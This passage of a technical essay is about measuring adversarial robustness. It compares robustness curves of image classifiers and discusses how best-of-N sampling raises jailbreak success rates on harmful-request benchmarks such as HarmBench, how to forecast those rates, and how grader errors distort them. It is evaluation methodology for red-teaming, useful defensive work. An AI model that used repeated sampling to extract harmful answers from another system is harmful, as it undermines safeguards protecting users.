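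The comparison also changes if the attempts go to different prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines three other summaries of p. The worst-query risk is the highest p among n prompts. The behavior frequency is the share of prompts with p above a threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one attempt. If the prompts are independent random draws, the expected aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − E[p])^n, so for a given n it depends only on the mean of p.

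| Summary | Model A | Model B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that fail within 100 attempts | 87% | 10% | B |
| Aggregate risk, 100 prompts | 87% | 99.4% | A |
| Worst-query risk, 100 prompts | 0.02 | 0.5 | A |
| Behavior frequency, threshold 0.01 | 100% | 10% | B |
| Behavior frequency, threshold 0.1 | 0% | 10% | A |

B looks more robust when each prompt is tried a hundred times, which is closer to the risk from someone who wants one particular answer. A looks more robust when a hundred prompts are tried once each, which is closer to the risk that at least one harmful answer appears among many users' requests.

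### The prompts that hold out longest

After k attempts, the prompts on which the model has not yet failed are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so the attack success rate at large k depends on how many prompts have a very small p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this using existing data on several AI systems and 159 prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. For any single prompt, the chance that the model has not yet failed falls exponentially with k. Averaged over prompts, it falls much more slowly for most systems, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. They prove that this happens when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions the reverse also holds. Llama 3 8B had no such tail of resistant prompts. It failed on every prompt within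 the sampling budget, and the attack success rate rose faster than it would under a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of shapes between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of prompts that hold out is then nearly proportional to k^(−α) when k is large, and the mean of p is α/(α + β). Two invented models show how α can outweigh the mean:

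| Attempts per prompt | Uneven model (α = 0.2, β = 1.8) | Even model (α = 1, β = 19) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 34.0% | 34.5% |
| 100 | 57% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 98% |

The even model is twice as safe as the uneven model at one attempt but becomes the less safe of the two at the tenth. Of the prompts still unbroken after 100 attempts, 63% of the uneven model's remain unbroken after 1,000, compared with about 12% of the even model's.

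Feng and colleagues also measured such a reversal, but between two attack methods rather than two models. Against GPT-4.1-mini on HarmBench, one method had a lower success rate than the other at one attempt but a higher rate at 15 attempts. The same formula applies when comparing models under a fixed attack method, so model rankings can reverse too.

### Estimating the rate at many attempts

With b attempts on a prompt and s successes, the obvious estimate of its failure probability within k attempts puts s/b in place of p. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe a standard alternative that is right on average,

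1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in 20 attempts and k = 5, this gives 25%, whereas the obvious estimate gives 22.6%. The obvious estimate is too low on average because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises.

The standard alternative works only up to k = b. Beyond that, the evaluator must extrapolate, which is hardest for prompts with no successes. With 20 attempts per prompt, two thirds of model A's prompts would show no successes and look just like B's safe ones. Kazdan and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by fitting a beta distribution to the success counts. They also direct more of the attempts to the prompts that have gone longest without a success.

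Feng and colleagues used a similar fit to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per prompt. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points (1.25 in their introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. A beta distribution has no prompts with p exactly zero, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Extrapolating to many more attempts would therefore be badly wrong for a model like B, whose rate never exceeds 10%.

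Jones and colleagues transform p, fit a straight line through the ten highest values in a small evaluation, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries, which avoids assuming a shape for the whole distribution. They tested this on Anthropic models with queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the transformed values. The gap was larger for forecasts of the share of queries with p above a threshold, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for their method and 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell-shaped curve.

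Predicting a ranking was harder. Jones and colleagues forecast which of two language models, one cheaper to run than the other, would write the query with the highest p for a fixed cost. Their forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two true values differed by more than a factor of 100.

### When two success rates measure different things

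In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published attack success rates are not comparable because they estimate different quantities. One earlier paper reported success rates against a Llama 2 model of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one. But the new method had 392 responses per prompt, from which an automatic scorer picked the most promising for grading, while the established method had one. A prompt with a success probability of p = 0.01 per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. So the two figures don't show which method is more effective with an equal number of attempts.

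To separate the effect of counting from the effect of the method, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts at each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with randomness. The spread of p explains this, as it does the crossing between models A and B. At more random settings, p fell for many prompts, but more prompts moved from almost zero to slightly above it.

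In another test, they sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, again with very random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same prompts with one attempt each, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Still, repetition alone may account for most of the difference between 31% and 88%.

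### How far the analogy with critical epsilon goes

The number of attempts, k, plays much the same role for a language model as ε does for a classifier. As k grows, the share of prompts on which the model has not yet failed falls, and the curves of two models can cross. The first attempt at which a model fails on a prompt corresponds to critical epsilon, but it is random, whereas critical epsilon is fixed for a given model and input. The expected number of attempts to the first failure is 1/p, where p is the probability of failure on each attempt. This is 50 for every prompt on model A and infinite for most prompts on model B, so the mean across prompts would be infinite for B, however vulnerable B is on its other prompts.

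There is also no agreed measure of how far one wording of a request is from another, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 means the same thing for every image and every classifier. An attempt is not a standard unit either, because one method may change the prompt each time and another may repeat it exactly. Each value of p applies only to a particular combination of prompt, model, attack method and sampling settings. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the formula for S(k) does not apply to methods that use the result of one attempt to choose the next, because p then changes between attempts.

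Whether an image classifier is right is a matter of comparing two labels. A language model's answer needs a grader, often another language model, and the grader makes mistakes. If it detects a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share u of safe answers, a true one-attempt success rate a appears as

t·a + u·(1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate is 50%. The grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply t = 0.76 and u = 0.16 for the first system, and t = 0.9 and u = 0.3 for the second. If the true rates were 55% and 45%, the measured rates would be 49% and 57%, so the safer system would look more dangerous. Claude 2.1 may be a real case, because graders often marked its distinctive safe response as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

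More attempts per prompt make a false alarm more likely. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, a prompt that never gets a harmful answer has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts. Model B's measured rate at 100 attempts would then be about 67% instead of 10%. Feng and colleagues' method doesn't remove this error, because its estimate of p includes the grader's decision.

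Finally, the average over prompts depends on which prompts are in the set. Harmful-prompt sets are usually small collections that researchers write or select, not random samples of what users or attackers ask. The 160 prompts in the test above came from a study that intended them to violate providers' usage policies, but they include a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answers the acceptable prompts gets a worse score without being less safe. The mix of prompts can also change which model ranks as safer. If B's vulnerable prompts made up 3% of the set instead of 10%, B would be safer than A at every number of attempts, including the first.

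## What an evaluation should report

When two models' curves cross, an evaluator who publishes a single number is choosing which perturbations matter. Readers can judge that choice only if the evaluator also explains it and shows both full curves, and few published evaluations do either.

### What researchers and standards bodies do now

Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers from 2019 and 2020, and only five covered a full range of ε. Three of the five analysed randomized smoothing, which gives every input a radius, and a fourth derived an error bound as a function of ε. Only the fifth measured a full curve that its method didn't already supply.

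There seems to be no similar count for 2025 and 2026, but a single fixed budget is still standard, according to *Adversarial Frontiers*. None of the 11 papers that Le and Cao surveyed, the latest from 2026, gave a confidence interval.

Leaderboards encourage the use of a single ε. *RobustBench: A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks the models in each table at one norm and one budget, and the worked example for its software package also uses a single budget, 8/255. But the tables also list ordinary accuracy, which is robust accuracy at ε = 0, so they give two points on each model's robust-accuracy curve. That is enough to reveal some of the crossings between curves.

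In a version of the CIFAR-10 table from late 2020, the third-ranked model has 60.65% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 87.67% ordinary accuracy. The fifth has 59.53% and 89.69%, so their measured curves cross between 0 and 8/255. The curves cross in this range for 10 of the 45 pairs among the top ten models, though one of these pairs differs in ordinary accuracy by only seven images out of 10,000. The sixth and seventh models tie at 57.14% robust accuracy, and the table doesn't show which is ahead just above or just below 8/255.

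The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), has sections on proving a "maximum stable space for perturbation resistance", which sounds close to critical epsilon. The second part, a standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), covers formal methods, the kind of proof that verifiers produce. The third part, on statistical methods, is a draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) that was open for comment from 2 February to 27 March 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026), so its wording may change.

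The draft requires an organization to set a pass mark before the assessment and justify it in writing. The pass mark limits the failure rate or the drop in performance, not the perturbation size, but the draft also recommends describing and justifying the intensity of the perturbations. For adversarial robustness, it suggests measuring the misclassification rate at "a fixed maximum input perturbation", which is one minus robust accuracy at a single ε. It doesn't require or recommend results at other sizes, although one of its examples for random noise increases the magnitude step by step.

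In its guidance on evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples to fool a trained model, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) instead asks developers to test defences against strong adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. It cites a study in which such attacks broke 13 published defences. This advice concerns how close the measured curve is to the true one, and does not specify which point on the curve to report.

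### Which summary suits which decision

A summary is useful if the decision depends on the feature that it measures.

| What the user knows or wants | Suitable summary | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's budget is ε | Robust accuracy at ε | Robustness at any other budget |
| A share σ of failures is acceptable | σ-quantile | How fragile the inputs below it are |
| The loss falls in proportion to the perturbation needed | Mean, usually capped | How the robustness is spread over inputs |
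| What a typical input withstands | Median | How fragile the weakest inputs are |

If the user knows both the budget and the acceptable share of failures, the evaluation can simply report whether each model passes. A user who accepts 5% failures at a budget of 4/255 can use any model with a robust accuracy of at least 95% at that budget. If two models pass, the user can choose between them by cost or ordinary accuracy.

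The case for the mean requires a loss that falls steadily as the attacker needs a larger perturbation. Such a loss normally reaches zero at some size T, beyond which the perturbation is so obvious that someone would stop it. If an input with critical epsilon c causes a loss of b(T − c) when c is below T and none otherwise, the expected loss is

b · (T − E[min(c(X), T)]).

The model with the lower expected loss is therefore the one with the higher mean critical epsilon after each input's value is capped at T. The uncapped mean is right only if no input has a critical epsilon above T.

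Often the user knows only roughly what an attacker can do. If the budget is a random quantity B, independent of the input, the probability of a correct answer is E[R(B)], the average height of the curve with each budget weighted by its probability. For example, if the budget is 4/255 with probability 0.6 and 7/255 with probability 0.4, then of the ten-image models in the section on summaries, model A is correct with probability 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 60% = 66%, and model B with probability 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. Model A is the better choice even though model B is 20 points more accurate at the more likely budget.

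The median is rarely suitable for security decisions because it stays the same no matter how fragile the weaker half of the inputs becomes. It is more useful for describing a model, or for comparing attacks when many of them fail at the largest perturbation size tried.

Some attackers don't limit the size of their changes in any norm. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, among which researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimizing a perturbation. Cropping can change most of an image's pixels by large amounts, so robust accuracy at 8/255 would be a poor measure of how well the detector resists such attacks. The detector's owner would learn more by measuring failures on cropped, masked and blurred pages.

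### Choosing ε from the data

The distances between classes limit how large ε can reasonably be. Suppose two images with different labels are a distance D apart. The image halfway between them is D/2 from each, and a classifier can give it only one label. Once ε reaches D/2, no classifier can be robust on both images.

This conflict begins at D/2. Risse and colleagues place its start at D, where one image can turn into the other. The table below halves the smallest ℓ∞ distances they measured and compares the results with budgets that researchers have used for training or testing.

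| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of that distance | Budgets in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 (34/255) | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 (9/255) | 4/255, 8/255 |

A budget of 8/255 is far below the limit for CIFAR-10 but close to it for traffic signs. Under the ℓ2 norm, the smallest distances are 3.61 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for traffic signs, and the limits are half of these distances, about 1.8 and 0.45. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is therefore too large for perfect robustness on traffic signs, even though the images in both datasets have the same dimensions.

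The share of images that have a neighbour from another class within 2ε is more informative than the smallest distance, which depends on a single pair of images. One close pair makes only one failure unavoidable. If the share is 1%, at most 1% of images must fail because of the data, and any further failures are due to the model. Both figures depend on the sample, because a larger sample may contain closer pairs. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and removed duplicates and corrupted images because these could have made the smallest distance misleadingly small.

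A perturbed image may also stop looking like its original class long before it is halfway to another image in the dataset. An evaluator can check this by asking people to label images perturbed by the proposed ε. At the other extreme, an attacker who must submit an ordinary 8-bit image file can't change any colour value by less than 1/255, so smaller ℓ∞ budgets have no practical meaning in that setting.

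For CIFAR-10, these limits leave a range from 1/255 to 34/255. The data can't narrow it further, so the evaluator has to justify a value within it based on what an attacker could do without being noticed or stopped.

### A reporting procedure

The following order keeps the results from influencing the choice of summary.

1. Before running any attack, write down the decision that the evaluation should inform, the norm, the summary with its ε, σ or cap, and the range of ε to plot. Give the reasons for each choice.
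2. Measure both models on the same inputs and plot both robust-accuracy curves. Draw each as a band between the lower limit from proofs and the upper limit from attacks. If no verifier can handle the networks, plot the attack results alone and label them as upper limits.
3. State whether the curves cross and between which perturbation sizes. Where the bands overlap, say that the order is undecided.
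4. Give the chosen summary for both models, and a confidence interval for the difference.
5. State how many inputs each model misclassified, how many remain unresolved, and what value each of these inputs received.
6. If the claim is about training methods, train several networks with each method, changing only the seed, and report every run.
7. Release the values for each input.

On the sixth step, Le and Cao warn against training with several seeds and reporting only the best network, because this amounts to tuning on the test set. Someone who needs a single network can still pick the best of several if they then test it on new inputs. The new score measures that network's robustness, but it is not evidence that the training method is better.

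For the last step, a useful file has one row per input and model, with the true label, the predicted label, the largest perturbation size proved safe, the smallest size shown to be unsafe, and the largest size tried. Readers can then calculate a different summary, compare models input by input, or add results from a stronger attack. Software exists for much of this work. Bosman and colleagues released their networks, their data and a Python package called VERONA that accepts different verifiers. Risse and colleagues released a module that computes attack-based curves for models in the main machine-learning frameworks.

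### A sample report

Suppose an operator has to choose between two hypothetical image classifiers, Alder and Birch. The operator expects attackers to change colour values by up to 4/255, so the summary is robust accuracy at that size. An evaluator tests both classifiers on the same 1,000 images and counts misclassified images as failures. Each range runs from the proved lower limit to the attack-based upper limit.

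| ε | Alder | Birch | More robust on these images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 91% | Alder |
| 1/255 | 90–92% | 86–88% | Alder |
| 2/255 | 81–84% | 81–85% | undecided |
| 4/255 | 62–66% | 71–75% | Birch |
| 8/255 | 30–38% | 49–57% | Birch |
| 12/255 | 8–17% | 27–39% | Birch |

The rest of the report could be as short as this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main result | At 4/255, Birch's robust accuracy is 5 to 13 points higher on the test images. Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 2 to 16 points. |
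| Crossing | The curves cross between 1/255 and 4/255. |
| Misclassified images | 40 for Alder and 90 for Birch, all counted as failures. |
| Unresolved at 4/255 | 40 images for each network, counted as failures in the lower limit and as robust in the upper limit. |
| Other seeds | Over five training runs, the upper limit at 4/255 ranged from 61% to 68% for Alder's training method and from 71% to 77% for Birch's. |
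| Data | A file gives both limits for every image and network. |

The 5-point figure is Birch's lower limit minus Alder's upper limit (71 − 66), and the 13-point figure is Birch's upper limit minus Alder's lower limit (75 − 62). To estimate the sampling error, suppose 150 images are proved robust for Birch but broken for Alder, while 100 are unbroken for Alder but not proved robust for Birch. The difference of 50 images then has a standard error of about 16 images, or 1.6 points. Allowing for two standard errors lowers the bottom of the range from 5 to about 2, and a similar calculation raises the top from 13 to about 16.

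The operator should choose Birch. Someone who expects attackers to change colour values by no more than 1/255 can see from the same report that Alder did better on these images. A leaderboard listing only robust accuracy at 4/255 would not have shown this.

### Objections

Leaderboards and automated model selection need one number for each model. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to "clearly identify the most successful ideas", based on more than 120 standardized evaluations, and readers can't easily rank that many curves by eye. A program that searches thousands of network designs needs a single score to maximize. Kielhöfer and colleagues similarly say that one representative value makes networks easier to compare directly.

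This is a good reason to rank by one number, but not to publish only that number. A leaderboard can sort by robust accuracy at 8/255 and still link each entry to its curve. It could also mark pairs of models whose curves don't cross, since their order doesn't depend on ε. A harder problem is that developers train for whatever number determines the ranking, as they may have done with average certified radius. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that publishing curves can't prevent this overfitting, though it can help detect it.

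When robustness is measured with attacks, testing fewer images can offset the extra computation that a curve needs. Testing 1,000 images at seven perturbation sizes takes at most 7,000 attack runs, compared with 10,000 for the whole CIFAR-10 test set at one size. The smaller sample raises the standard error from 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points when robust accuracy is near 50%, which is still small enough to detect a large crossing. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used binary search to produce curves of accuracy against perturbation size for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with 20 attack steps at each size for attackers who have full access to the model. Attacks designed to find the smallest successful perturbation don't need a search over sizes.

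Complete verification required too much computation even for some of the networks that Bosman and colleagues measured, and current verifiers can't handle the largest networks. For those networks, an evaluator can report only the attack results, labelled as upper limits, and readers can't tell how far below them the true curve lies. Choosing a single ε would not solve this, because the verifier would also leave many inputs unresolved at that ε.

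Authors can also pick the favourable part of a curve, by plotting only a range in which their model leads or by describing only that range in the abstract. Authors who report one ε can be just as selective, and their readers can't tell. Fixing the summary and the plotted range in advance helps only if readers can verify the date, for example from a plan published before the experiments. The draft ISO/IEC standard would require organizations to set and document their pass marks before the assessment, but academic papers on robustness have no established equivalent. Authors can therefore still be selective in how they describe their results, but much less so in the results themselves if the per-input values are public.

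Finally, reporting a quantile requires choosing σ instead of ε. Kielhöfer and colleagues reply that users already know what share of failures they can accept. This argument is convincing when users do have such a tolerance and the failures are spread over inputs that nobody has selected.

Choosing σ is easier than choosing ε only in some applications, and the argument that it is easier is much less convincing when the attacker chooses the input. If 5% of inputs are vulnerable and an attacker can try 20 of them at random, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for a vulnerable input before making any attempt. The tolerance an engineer would set for random defects is then far too high. The user needs a much smaller σ, and estimating the quantile at that σ takes many more test inputs. A user who doubts the evaluator's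 σ needs the whole curve to read off another quantile.
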